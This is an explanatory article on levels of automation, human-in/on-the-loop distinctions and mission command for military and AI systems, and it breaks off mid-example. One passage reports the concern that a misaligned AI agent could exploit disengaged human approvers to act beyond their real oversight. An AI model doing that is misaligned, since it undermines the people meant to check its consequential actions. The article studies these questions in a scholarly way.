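# Levels of automation and bounded delegation in human-machine command

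## Delegating decisions to machines: the basic terms

Human-machine command is the division of military decisions between the people in a chain of command and the machines they use. A level of automation is a rank on a scale that describes how a person and a machine share a decision. Bounded delegation is a grant of authority with limits. For example, a commander may let a machine act only against certain targets, inside a certain area, or until a certain hour. Much of the vocabulary comes from engineers who studied remote control in the 1960s and 1970s, and the rest comes from armed forces, which have longer experience of deciding what a commander may leave to subordinates. Pilots, power-station operators and stock exchanges also have to decide how much to delegate to machines.

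Air defence at sea is a convenient example for learning the terms because everything happens within a minute. On 30 January 2024, a cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, came within about a mile of the American destroyer USS Gravely in the Red Sea. American destroyers had previously intercepted such missiles at eight miles or more, according to CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*. The Gravely shot this one down with its last layer of defence, the Phalanx, an automated gun that can fire up to 4,500 rounds a minute, according to Lendon's *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*.

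Houthi cruise missiles fly at around 1,100 kilometres an hour, according to *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024). At that speed, a missile flying straight at a ship covers eight miles in about 42 seconds and the last mile in about five.

The destroyer USS Carney engaged Houthi weapons 51 times during an eight-month deployment. Its captain, Commander Jeremy Robertson, told Task & Purpose and other reporters that his crew took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" to determine whether a missile was inbound, whether the ship's weapons could reach it, and whether any sailor was out on deck and might get hurt. Navy Times' *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment* connects the timing with ballistic missiles, which arrive faster than cruise missiles, so it is only a rough guide to what the Gravely's crew faced.

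Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) reports that the official who confirmed the Gravely incident would not explain why the crew needed the gun when the ship carries longer-range weapons. The US military also did not specify whether the Gravely was the target, according to The Maritime Executive's *Houthi Missile Got Within a Mile of a U.S. Navy Destroyer* (2024). The incident is good evidence about timing but not about how the crew and the gun divided the work, so the settings described below are hypothetical.

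### Automation and autonomy

Automation means a machine doing all or part of a task that a person would otherwise do. The MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan also defines it broadly in *Automation*, as whatever machines do for people faster, more accurately or more efficiently than people could do it directly. On a destroyer, automation includes tracking a missile and turning the gun towards it. Autonomy is the range of choices a machine may make without a person's approval.

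Automation and autonomy can vary separately. Suppose a ship's crew sets a gun to search, track and aim, and then to wait until somebody presses a button. Later they set it to fire by itself at anything fast that is closing on the ship. The hardware is the same and the gun has taken over only one more task, the button press, but it has much more autonomy because it now makes the decision to shoot. A dishwasher has high automation and little autonomy, since it does nearly the whole job but makes almost no decisions.

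*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reports general agreement that autonomy is a spectrum, and finds no accepted standard for calling a given weapon fully autonomous. Under the US policy it quotes, the test is whether a system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Engineers have divided the spectrum into steps, most famously in a ten-level scale from the 1970s.

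### What a commander can hand over

Command is the authority and responsibility to decide. Control is directing how people or machines carry out the decision. The Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024) and the US Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019) both describe command as more of an art and control as more of a science, on the grounds that control deals with things a staff can measure, such as distances, rates of movement and the time an action takes. That probably helps explain why people delegated control to machines first.

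On the destroyer, the captain's decision to use the gun to defend the ship against missiles in these waters belongs to command. Turning the barrels and correcting the aim belong to control. The choice to fire at a particular object at a particular moment is harder to classify. It could carry out a decision the captain made hours ago, or be a new decision about a new object, which might turn out to be a friendly aircraft.

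Joey Gagnard, a columnist on defence technology, leans towards the first reading. In The Cipher Brief's *A Path to Understanding Autonomy in Defense Technology*, he argues that autonomy lets a commander delegate control to a machine while keeping command. One of his sample orders, for a battlefield without civilians, is to identify and destroy targets in a defined area. But a machine given that order decides for itself which objects are targets, which seems like too much to call control. Hepworth and colleagues go further in Gagnard's direction. They expect the human role to move from control towards command as robots gain autonomy, and they object that the popular standard of "meaningful human control" assumes somebody micromanages the machine. The Australian Defence Force holds that command depends on actions only human beings can perform, whatever the technology. It offers little argument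 for this, but its position does mean that an Australian officer cannot delegate command itself to a machine.

A commander can delegate authority but keeps overall responsibility. Authority is the right and power to decide or act, and a subordinate who receives it may decide in the commander's name within specified areas. Responsibility is the obligation to see that the work is done properly and to answer for the result. FM 6-0, an older US Army manual, says commanders can delegate authority but "cannot delegate responsibility". Under the Australian wording, commanders may delegate responsibility for particular tasks but keep overall responsibility for the mission.

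Under Australian doctrine, a commander is accountable for whatever happens on his watch, regardless of personal knowledge, contribution or fault. The manual's example is a 2017 raid in Yemen in which American forces lost a serviceman and an aircraft and caused between four and 12 civilian casualties. The head of US Central Command, who was responsible for the whole region, accepted responsibility for the raid in public testimony. Criminal liability is narrower. Under the Australian criminal code, a commander is liable for a subordinate's breach of the law of war if he knew of it or was reckless about it, and then failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or report it. A captain whose gun shot down the wrong aircraft would be accountable whether or not he had committed a crime.

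Delegation to a person also creates a second layer of accountability, because the subordinate must answer to the commander for how he used the authority. When a captain delegates to a gun, that layer is missing because a gun cannot be held accountable. The people who chose, tested, set and supervised the gun must therefore share all of the responsibility.

### In, on and out of the loop

The loop is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting that ends, in this case, with a shot. The easiest way to tell whether a human is in, on or out of the loop is to ask what happens if the person says nothing. With a human in the loop, the machine doesn't fire, because it needs a person's approval. With a human on the loop, the machine fires unless a supervising person stops it. With a human out of the loop, the machine fires and nobody can approve or stop the shot in time.

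One gun can be in all three conditions on the same afternoon. In this example, it opens fire when a missile is a mile away, and the crew's time is nine to 20 seconds, Robertson's figure.

- The radar picks up the missile at eight miles, and the gun waits for a button. The missile takes about 37 seconds to reach the one-mile mark. Even a crew that needs the full 20 seconds can look, think and press. The human is in the loop.
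- The radar picks up the missile at eight miles, and the gun will fire by itself. The crew has the same 37 seconds, this time to notice a mistake and hold fire. The human is on the loop.
- The gun is still set to fire by itself, but the radar first sees the missile at two miles. About five seconds remain before the gun fires, and the crew's best time is nine. The human is out of the loop, although nobody has touched a switch.

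The setting determines what happens by default. A supervisor can change the outcome only during the intervention window, the time between the moment they can see what the machine will do and the last moment to stop it. A crew could still require a button press before the gun fires at two miles, but the missile would then be about ten seconds from the hull, and a slow decision would mean a hit. The automatic setting removes that danger, but the gun may fire at something it shouldn't.

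### Supervisory control

Engineers call the crew's job in the automatic settings supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and watches while a computer runs the process directly. The idea came out of work on teleoperators, machines with sensors and arms that a person operates from a distance. Sheridan recounts in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that by 1965 laboratory experiments had shown how badly a signal delay disrupts this work. The operator moves the arm a little, stops, waits for the delayed picture, and moves again. In 1967, Sheridan and his colleague William Ferrell proposed that the operator send the machine a goal and let a computer at the far end handle the movements. The arrangement helped even without a delay, because the machine sometimes had to react faster than its operator could to avoid colliding with something or dropping what it held.

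*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people might control undersea vehicles and their manipulators with different degrees of automation. *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation* (Brooks and Sheridan) describes SUPERMAN, an experimental system in which the person handled the unpredictable parts of a job and the machine did the well-defined subtasks. For example, an operator could program the arm to take a nut off a bolt by gripping it, turning it half a circle and pulling, then letting go and turning again if the nut resisted. The operator could interrupt at any point by pressing a stop button or pulling on the control stick.

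Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, give the strict definition of supervisory control. One or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it now and then, and receive information from it. The computer closes the control loop itself, meaning that it senses the results of its actions and corrects them on its own. They compare this to a manager who gives staff general directions and gets summaries back. Their simplest example of an override is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open".

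They divide the supervisor's work into five tasks: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience. (Sheridan elsewhere counts six, treating fault diagnosis as a separate task.) On a destroyer, planning means deciding what the gun may shoot at before the ship enters dangerous water, and instructing means choosing the gun's settings. The crew then monitors the gun and, if necessary, intervenes to hold fire. Learning comes afterwards. Robertson said the Navy has studied the Carney's engagements with particular attention to speed.

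Of these tasks, monitoring and small adjustments are continuous, while learning feeds back into planning only at long intervals. In an engagement that lasts seconds, a person has time to monitor and perhaps intervene once. If there is no time for either, the only human decisions that affect the shot are those people made earlier, when they planned and gave the instructions.

### Why armed forces delegate at all

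The Gravely illustrates speed, the reason for delegating that is hardest to dispute, because training cannot give a crew more time before a missile arrives. Another reason is the number of threats a crew may face at once. On 7 May 2026, according to CENTCOM (2026), the US command for the Middle East, Iranian forces launched multiple missiles, drones and small boats as three American destroyers passed through the Strait of Hormuz. *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* (Bahtic, 2026) reports that USS Spruance downed 12 drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles over a whole deployment. Such totals show that the problem is current but give little indication of how many threats a crew faced at once. Numbers also matter on the attacking side, where each operator now runs one aircraft and Gagnard wants one operator to run many.

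Radio links fail, or an enemy jams them. The US Army tells commanders to anticipate intermittent communication and adjust their level of control to it. It wrote that advice for human subordinates, but the advice applies even more strongly to a drone that cannot improvise. Danger to crews is the oldest of the four reasons, and it led people to send machines to the sea floor instead of divers.

The four reasons justify different amounts of autonomy. Danger is a reason only to keep people at a distance, and a person with a good link can steer a machine from far away. A lost link justifies some freedom of choice, but only until the link returns. Speed justifies letting a machine act within seconds on a narrow question, such as whether a fast object is about to hit the ship, but not letting it choose its own missions. Gagnard also argues that machines keep up pressure that tired people cannot.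 This would support much wider delegation, but he asserts the benefit without measuring it.

In any such arrangement, who has the authority to decide and who can in fact decide are separate questions. When the missile is eight miles away, the captain has the authority and can use it. At two miles, the captain still has the authority, but only the gun is fast enough to act.

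## Scales that rank how much a machine decides

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts published a list of what men do better, including improvisation and judgment, and what machines do better, including responding quickly and applying force precisely. A designer who follows the list assigns each task entirely to a person or a machine, which rules out a gun that suggests a target but fires only when a person presses a button. Sheridan recalls in a textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that he and William Verplank wanted to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. Their 1978 study of undersea vehicles therefore set out ten levels, from a person deciding everything to a computer deciding everything.

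### The ten levels of Sheridan and Verplank

The original table ran to three pages. Most later writers use a condensed version, which *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) gives in roughly these terms:

1. The computer offers no help, and the person takes every decision and action.
2. The computer offers a complete set of alternatives.
3. The computer narrows the alternatives to a few.
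4. The computer suggests one alternative.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

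The 1978 version starts slightly higher. At its lowest level, the person does everything up to and including the decision, and the computer carries it out. This suits an arm on the sea floor, which nobody could move by hand.

The decisive step is from level 5 to level 6, where a human in the loop becomes a human on the loop. The sensing, calculation and recommendation can be identical at both levels. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), a critique of the phrase "human in the loop", finds that levels usually differ in this way, by sequence and initiative, such as whether a machine waits for an instruction or acts unless somebody halts it.

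A captain choosing between the two levels has to judge whether a missed missile or a mistaken shot is more likely, and which would be worse.

At level 6, a person's veto is useful only if there is time to use it. In the 1978 wording, the computer informs the person in plenty of time to stop it, while the condensed version allows only a restricted time. Neither specifies how long. The destroyer's gun on its automatic setting is at level 6 whether the radar first detects the missile at eight miles or at two. But at two miles the crew has no time to use its veto, so the gun is effectively at level 7.

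Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the person sees, the middle levels in what permission the computer needs, and levels 7 to 10 mainly in what the computer reports afterwards. A report can't call back a shell that has been fired, though it may help the crew stop the next burst. The levels come in a sensible order, but the steps between them are not equal, so averaging two levels would be meaningless.

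People who work with automation have still found the scale useful for describing systems. An article on SKYbrary, an aviation safety site, applies it to air traffic controllers' workstations, where decision aids at levels 2 to 5, none of which act without approval, were beginning to appear.

### Four functions, each with its own level

Sheridan later helped to divide the single scale by function. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. A system therefore has four levels of automation, one for each function.

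The collision-avoidance system on airliners is highly automated in the first three functions but not at all in the fourth, carrying out the action. It finds the range, altitude and bearing of nearby aircraft, tests whether any of them is a threat, and picks a climb or a descent. If the other aircraft carries the same equipment, the two systems coordinate their choices. The system doesn't move the aircraft's controls, so the pilot has to fly the manoeuvre.

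Two simplified examples of military systems show why the profile matters. One is the destroyer's gun on its automatic setting. The other is a targeting aid, a headquarters program that searches drone video for missile launchers and sends an officer a shortlist.

| Function | Gun on its automatic setting | Targeting aid |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High: the radar searches and tracks by itself | High: the program takes in more video than the staff could watch |
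| Analysing it | High: the computer works out speed and course and flags objects closing on the ship | High: the program labels vehicles and scores its confidence in each label |
| Choosing an action | High: the gun fires unless the crew objects (level 6) | Low: the officer picks from a shortlist (level 3) |
| Carrying it out | High: the gun aims, fires and corrects | None: an aircrew flies to the target and releases the weapon |

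The aid ranks well below the gun on choosing, and its owners could truthfully say that a human selects every target. But suppose the video shows 2,000 vehicles and the program lists 20 as launchers. The officer studies the list, rejects two and approves 18. Nobody has looked at the other 1,980 vehicles, so the officer will miss any launcher among them. If the officer's orders are to strike launchers, a truck misidentified as a launcher is likely to be destroyed.

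The two rejections show that the officer was making choices, but not that the choices helped. Suppose two of the 20 vehicles are really water tankers. An officer who had only the program's labels and rejected two vehicles at random would have a 1 in 190 chance of catching both tankers. To do much better, the officer needs evidence independent of those labels, such as the original video or a report from someone on the ground, and time to look at it. If nobody can check the program's analysis, it may determine the outcome before the officer starts choosing.

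The gun's analysis is also automatic, but it only has to determine whether an object is fast and heading for the ship, which radar can measure. Judging whether a truck under a tarpaulin carries missiles requires interpretation. Ranking the two systems by who chooses would make the aid look much safer than the gun, when it may be less safe.

The boundaries between the functions are debatable, though. If the program lists only vehicles with a confidence score above 90%, that cut-off seems to be part of the analysis, and it is also a choice, made by whoever set up the program, about which vehicles an officer may consider. A four-part profile helps a reviewer find such decisions, but it doesn't settle which function each one belongs to.

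### Scales for operators, drivers and AI agents

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) define ten levels by assigning monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it to the person, the computer or both. They tested the levels on a simulated control task. They wanted intermediate levels that would keep an operator involved, because people who only watch a machine tend to lose track of what it is doing. In their earlier *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, they class all supervisory control and monitoring as "out-of-the-loop" work. This use of the phrase is looser than the military one because it includes people who have lost track of the machine but may still have time to stop it.

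Endsley and Kaber's scale separates generating options from selecting one, which helps with cases like the targeting aid. At level 7, a "rigid system", the computer alone generates the options and the person must pick from its list. At level 8, "automated decision making", both can contribute options but the computer picks. It isn't obvious that the person has more control at level 7. The targeting aid is closest to a rigid system, except that an aircrew carries out the strike. It is therefore at about level 7 on this scale, but at level 3 on Sheridan and Verplank's.

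The best-known scale outside research is SAE J3016, the engineering society SAE's standard for driving automation. Its six levels are easiest to understand by asking who must act when the system fails. At level 0, the driver does all the sustained driving. At level 1, the car handles either steering or speed, and at level 2 it handles both, but the driver must watch throughout and correct its mistakes. At level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions and the driver may stop watching, but must take over when alerted. At level 4, the car must handle its own failures, though it drives only in certain areas or conditions. Level 5 removes those restrictions. At levels 4 and 5, the driver need not be ready to take control at all times (Papadimitriou, 2020).

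Level 3 is the awkward one because it frees drivers from paying attention but relies on them to respond in time. According to the trade publication EE World, David Kaber has proposed a version that gives the driver more to do, particularly in navigation and in monitoring the surroundings and the system.

The standard also excludes automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, as Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. A car that brakes by itself in an emergency can therefore still be at level 0. That may be reasonable in a standard about sustained driving, but emergency braking is the car function most like the Phalanx, since both act within seconds, without approval, to prevent a collision. A military scale modelled on J3016 would have to include functions of this kind.

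*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names five levels after the user's role. AI agents are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. The paper illustrates every level with the same model, tools and request, in which the user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy.

- As an operator, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises a report on request.
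- As a collaborator, the user splits the work with the agent and can take over the agent's share at any time.
- As a consultant, the user advises while the agent leads. The user can pause the agent and ask for changes but cannot take over.
- As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it gets stuck, needs a password or wants a signature for a consequential step.
- As an observer, the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing else.

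Because only the design changes, Feng and colleagues conclude that developers choose how autonomous an agent is, separately from how capable it is. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to act intentionally. A program that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with given tools and in a given environment. A new tool could invalidate the certificate. To find an agent's level, testers would first run it without help, then increase user involvement until it passed. This test fits poorly with the paper's argument that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability. The least help an agent needs to pass looks much like a measure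 of its capability, and a developer could still make a highly capable agent ask permission at every step.

Feng and colleagues worry that disengaged users at the approver level will rubber-stamp requests, a problem familiar from weapons. They also worry that a misaligned agent, one whose aims conflict with the user's, could exploit this. They see little difference in risk between an agent that can earn money on its own and one that needs a single easy approval to do it.

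Many other scales for AI agents have appeared, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets several side by side. In one, level 2 is "AI as a consultant", whereas in Feng and colleagues' scheme the consultant is the user and the level is 3, so a level number means little unless the scale is named. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) adapts the driving levels to agents in general, and *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) matches five levels of its own to approximate ranges on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

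| Scale | Levels | What separates the levels | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 1–10 | Who chooses, and what the person hears | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| Endsley and Kaber | 1–10 | Who monitors, generates options, selects and implements | The person decides and the computer carries it out |
| SAE J3016 | 0–5 | Who drives, and who must act after a failure | The car drives and the driver takes over on request |
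| Feng and colleagues | 1–5 | The user's role | The agent leads and asks for advice |

### The case against levels

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) advised the Pentagon to abandon levels of automation. The committee of outside advisers behind the report had reviewed many of the department's own studies of levels. Their main objection was that a vehicle does not operate at one level for a whole mission. It performs many functions, often at the same time, and people may control some of them while the computer handles others. For example, a drone can take off and follow a route by itself while its crew makes every decision about weapons, so no single level describes it.

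The Board thought that levels had also done practical damage. The armed services had turned them into development roadmaps in which each milestone was a more autonomous machine. Developers then built functions to reach the next milestone instead of asking which combination of people and machines would do the job. The Board blamed this for brittle designs that needed extra staff when conditions changed. It reported that planners had expected 20 continuous drone patrols and that demand had grown to 85, with 170 people commonly supporting a single combat air patrol. Those figures show that demand exceeded what planners had designed for, but they are weak evidence that using levels caused the staffing problem.

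Jamieson and Skraaning cite a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which found that several airlines had written a simple series of cockpit automation levels into their procedures. The airlines learned from experience that the automation didn't fit such a series. Pilots can select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately. Even three features that can each be on or off give eight combinations, and nobody can say whether the autopilot without the automatic throttle is a higher level than the reverse. The airlines removed the levels and rewrote their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation.

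Jamieson and Skraaning also describe a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling where a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful and nobody said yes. That is weak evidence against levels. Their more serious criticism is that a system's level has poorly predicted trained operators' performance in complex work, and they suspect that the concept itself is faulty.

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, disputes the assumption that more automation must mean less human control. He replaces the single scale with two axes, one for automation and one for human control, and argues that good designs often score high on both. For example, people who use highly automated cameras still think of themselves as operating them, and a surgical robot lets a surgeon make finer cuts.

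This works well for the targeting aid. Its designers could let the officer replay the original video, change the confidence cut-off and inspect a sample of the vehicles the program left out. This would give the officer more control without reducing the work the program does. The gun is harder to improve this way. Shneiderman puts defensive weapons alongside airbags and pacemakers, under high automation and low human control, because there is no time for a person to intervene. So the trade-off he calls unnecessary seems real when a decision has to come within seconds, at least for the individual shot.

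Others object to dividing the work at all. The Board's report prompted Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues to examine common misconceptions about autonomy in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. Jeffrey Bradshaw and his co-author Matthew Johnson have argued that people and machines working together are interdependent, so a table showing who does what misses much of the design problem. A crew that hands tracking to a computer then has to work out what the computer is tracking and whether it has lost anything. The crew may also need to tell the computer that a friendly helicopter is about to take off. A scale that records only who tracks and who fires omits both tasks.

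The critics disagree about what should replace levels. Johnson and his colleagues want machines designed as something like teammates. Shneiderman rejects the comparison and wants computers that support people without being presented as partners.

### What the defenders claim

Sheridan replies that the scale in the 1978 report was never meant as guidance for design. In 2000 he said he was surprised that people had taken the published levels so seriously. He has since argued, in a commentary quoted by EE World, that a science of dividing work between people and automation may be unachievable, and that designing large systems will remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

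The Defense Science Board partly agrees with him. In its account, Sheridan supplied a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine are interacting at a given moment, and others misread it as a series of levels for vehicles to advance through. The Board's main criticism therefore does not apply to the 1978 scale itself. This is a weaker defense of the 2000 model, which Sheridan co-wrote. Parasuraman and colleagues offer that model as an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, with the effects on human performance as the main test. To serve that purpose, the model has to predict those effects reasonably well.

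Other defenders want to repair the predictions. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others can answer some of the doubts about its usefulness. Kaber, whose article provoked the exchange, admits that experiments on levels have given inconsistent results. Jamieson and Skraaning report that he would still keep levels because they are handy and researchers have nothing better to offer designers. The two reply that a model that predicts badly is not handy, and that the lack of a replacement is no reason to keep it. They seem right about prediction, but levels could still be useful as labels even if they predict nothing.

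A regulator who wants to treat a car that needs an attentive driver differently from one that does not needs a defined boundary between them, and J3016 provides one that manufacturers already know. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for grading the risks of a company's AI agents, cites the driving levels as an example of a scale that can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice. It adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones.

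The Board rejected the single number, but its replacement framework departs less from the earlier scales than its language suggests. The Board still asked designers to state which functions belong to the person and which to the computer, and how the division changes between phases of a mission and between ranks, from the operator of one vehicle up to the mission commander. Much of the framework amounts to a four-function profile redrawn for every phase and rank. It also lists trade-offs, such as the one between performing best in expected conditions and coping with surprises. A 2015 Pentagon briefing, Bornstein's *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, repeated the framework.

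### What a level tells a commander

A level is most useful in an order when it covers one function for a stated period. If the order is "The gun is at level 6 for firing until we leave the strait", every member of the crew knows that the gun will fire unless someone objects. The captain can also compare two settings of the same gun, because moving from level 5 to level 6 makes one obvious change. "The ship's defences are at level 6" is much less helpful, because it leaves unclear whether the radar operator can still remove an aircraft from the list of threats.

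Even a well-written level leaves out how long the veto window lasts, how often the machine is wrong, what else is flying nearby, and whether the crew has any evidence apart from the machine's own display. These change during a voyage while the level stays the same. A setting that is sensible in empty ocean may be dangerous under an airline route, much as a new environment can invalidate one of Feng and colleagues' certificates.

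A level also doesn't establish who is responsible for the result, and Kaber lists this among the standard criticisms. If the gun at level 6 destroys an airliner, we can infer from its level only that nobody had to approve the shot.

The Board's most important message for commanders was that people supervise every system to some degree. When a gun's crew has five seconds to object, that is true only if choosing the gun's setting beforehand counts as supervision.

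## Mission command, and whether a machine can be a subordinate

Generals have always had to rely on decisions they made beforehand, because nobody can watch every part of a battle. Western armies mostly deal with this through mission command, in which the superior states an operation's purpose and limits, and the subordinate chooses the method. If a commander can direct a lieutenant this way, perhaps a commander could also direct a robot this way.

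### From Jena to the current manual

After Napoleon defeated the Prussian army at Jena in 1806, Gerhard von Scharnhorst, August von Gneisenau and other officers began reforming it. The debate they started lasted for decades. According to the US Army manual *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019), it centred on the realisation that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did, and would respond faster if they could act on what they saw.

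Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, thought no plan was reliable beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. He therefore wanted orders to state the objective and leave tactics to the people on the spot. He argued that a commander who kept intervening took on other people's work and soon had more than he could do. The Prussians tried the approach in wars against Denmark, Austria and France, and the German army wrote it into its regulations in 1888. The German name for it is *Auftragstaktik*, or "mission tactics".

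*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* attributes the Prussian system of mission command mainly to nineteenth-century inventions, which let armies move too fast and spread too far apart for one person to direct them. The article also quotes John Boyd, an American air force colonel and strategist, who compared mission command to a contract in which the subordinate agrees to serve the superior's intent and the superior agrees to give the subordinate wide freedom in how to carry it out.

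The US Army defines mission command as command that lets subordinates decide and act locally, as far as the situation allows. NATO's definition combines centralised intent with decentralised execution. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* warns against reading this to mean that a commander delegates only execution, since even the Russian army, with its rigid and centralised command, leaves execution to subordinates. By the same reasoning, the destroyer's gun on its automatic setting isn't under mission command in any interesting sense, because it executes without help but makes no choice about how to defend the ship.

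### A mission order and what it leaves open

The US Army's model of a mission order is a letter that Ulysses S. Grant, the Union commander in the American Civil War, sent to William T. Sherman on 4 April 1864. Grant asked Sherman to move against Joseph Johnston's Confederate army, break it up, and then get as far into enemy territory as he could, damaging the resources that supported the war. He did not give Sherman a plan of campaign and left him free to carry out the work "in your own way", but asked to see Sherman's plan as early as possible.

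The order leaves open the route, the timetable, and whether to attack Johnston directly or manoeuvre around him. Sherman replied six days later with a plan, in which he promised to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or against Nathaniel Banks, another Union general. In the passage the manual quotes, Grant had said only that he wanted all parts of the army to work together, without mentioning reinforcements. Sherman seems to have inferred that he should stop Johnston from sending any.

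Orders to small units can be shorter still. This invented one is for a lieutenant with 30 soldiers:

> An enemy column will reach the bridge tonight. Keep it on the east bank until 0600 so that the brigade can withdraw along the river road. Do not fire into the village. Blow up the bridge if you are about to lose it.

The task is to keep the column on the east bank, and the purpose is to let the brigade withdraw. The lieutenant decides where to put her soldiers, when to open fire, and what counts as being about to lose the bridge. If she sees the last of the brigade pass at 0200, she can reasonably conclude that holding until 0600 would risk lives for nothing. The commander might instead give the same order to a group of armed robots.

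### The seven principles applied to a machine

The US Army lists seven principles of mission command. Robert Bunker of the US Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute assessed whether armed robots could meet them in *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control* (2020). He concluded that mission command is "solely meant for human-to-human C2 [command and control]". Viher (2020), in a review of the paper, gives his verdict on each principle.

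Competence is the newest of the seven principles of mission command, added by the Army in 2019, according to Small Wars Journal's *Empowering a Mission Command Climate*. Bunker accepts that a machine can be competent, in the sense of acting successfully or effectively. Engineers can measure how often a robot at the bridge hits a moving vehicle. But the Army also expects subordinates to show good judgment when they use their initiative, which is hard to test on a firing range.

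Bunker rejects mutual trust altogether because he considers trust an emotion that people build through shared experience. Under Army doctrine, trust also has a practical purpose, because subordinates use their initiative more readily when they believe their commander will back them. A robot needs no such encouragement, but dropping the subordinate's trust in the commander entirely would be a mistake. A lieutenant who distrusts a plan hesitates and asks questions, which warns the commander that something may be wrong.

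The commander's trust in the robot also raises problems. *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Michael, 2020) cites a survey of soldiers who direct air strikes from the ground. They saw drones as riskier and less trustworthy than crewed aircraft, although those with more experience of drones were more likely to prefer drones. Since people fly those drones remotely, the soldiers' answers may have more to do with the pilot's distance than with machine judgment. Soldiers can also trust a machine too much. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply robot that follows one sergeant everywhere. The platoon takes this for loyalty, but the cause is a quirk in how the robot's program weighs familiar data.

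Bunker argues that a machine can share a logical understanding of a situation but not a moral one. At the bridge, the robots could store the village as an area on the map where they must not fire. If the villagers have fled to a barn outside that area, the lieutenant will know that the rule was meant to protect people, but the robots may not.

Commander's intent, a short statement of the purpose and the end state wanted, matters most when the plan fails. Bunker thinks machines can follow it only in problems that mathematics can define well, such as chess, go or poker. A battle is much harder to define. An enemy may even want robots to succeed at their immediate task, if the civilian deaths the robots cause bring in recruits. A programmer can tell robots to leave once a brigade has gone, but commanders state their intent to cover the cases nobody listed. The boundary Bunker drew has moved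 since 2020, because AI programs can now read an order in plain language, explain its purpose and suggest a new plan. Doing this reliably is harder when the enemy is trying to deceive them, for example with a false report that the brigade has left.

Mission orders state the result and leave out the method. Bunker again gives a mixed answer on whether a machine can work from such orders. Giving a machine an objective is easy enough, but the US Army also tells commanders to leave out anything that standard procedures or common understanding already cover. The lieutenant doesn't need to be told to let an ambulance cross. Somebody has to have given the robots that knowledge beforehand, so a four-sentence order to a machine depends on a great deal of earlier work.

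Disciplined initiative is the duty to act within the commander's intent when orders no longer fit. Subordinates should contact the commander if time permits. If they can't, they must depart from their orders, and if they are unsure whether to ask or act, they should act. Even in normal conditions, the Army wants them to report what they intend to do, then do it unless the commander refuses. This is close to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, so commanders already supervise people roughly as a crew supervises an automatic gun. Bunker allows machines this kind of initiative only for well-defined problems.

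He is more generous about risk acceptance, arguing that a machine can calculate the likely outcomes. This seems too generous. A robot might estimate a 10% chance of losing the bridge in the next hour, but whether to accept that risk also depends on how many lives the bridge is worth, which a person has to decide.

### The case for meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues think Bunker underrates machines. They want to replace meaningful human control as the standard for military robots with "meaningful human command", in which a machine acts on its own within a human commander's intent. Devitt (2023) introduced the phrase for a system of directives that people write in advance, but Hepworth and colleagues apply it to mission command. They argue that constant supervision requires a radio link that an enemy can jam, and that it slows the machine down.

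Their main illustration is a fictional rescue. A soldier is badly wounded, and anti-aircraft weapons keep helicopters away, so the commander turns to a robotic ground vehicle. It proposes three routes: a fast one across open ground, a partly covered one, and a well-hidden one that is slow and steep. The commander picks the second and tells the vehicle to prioritize concealment over speed. If a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do.

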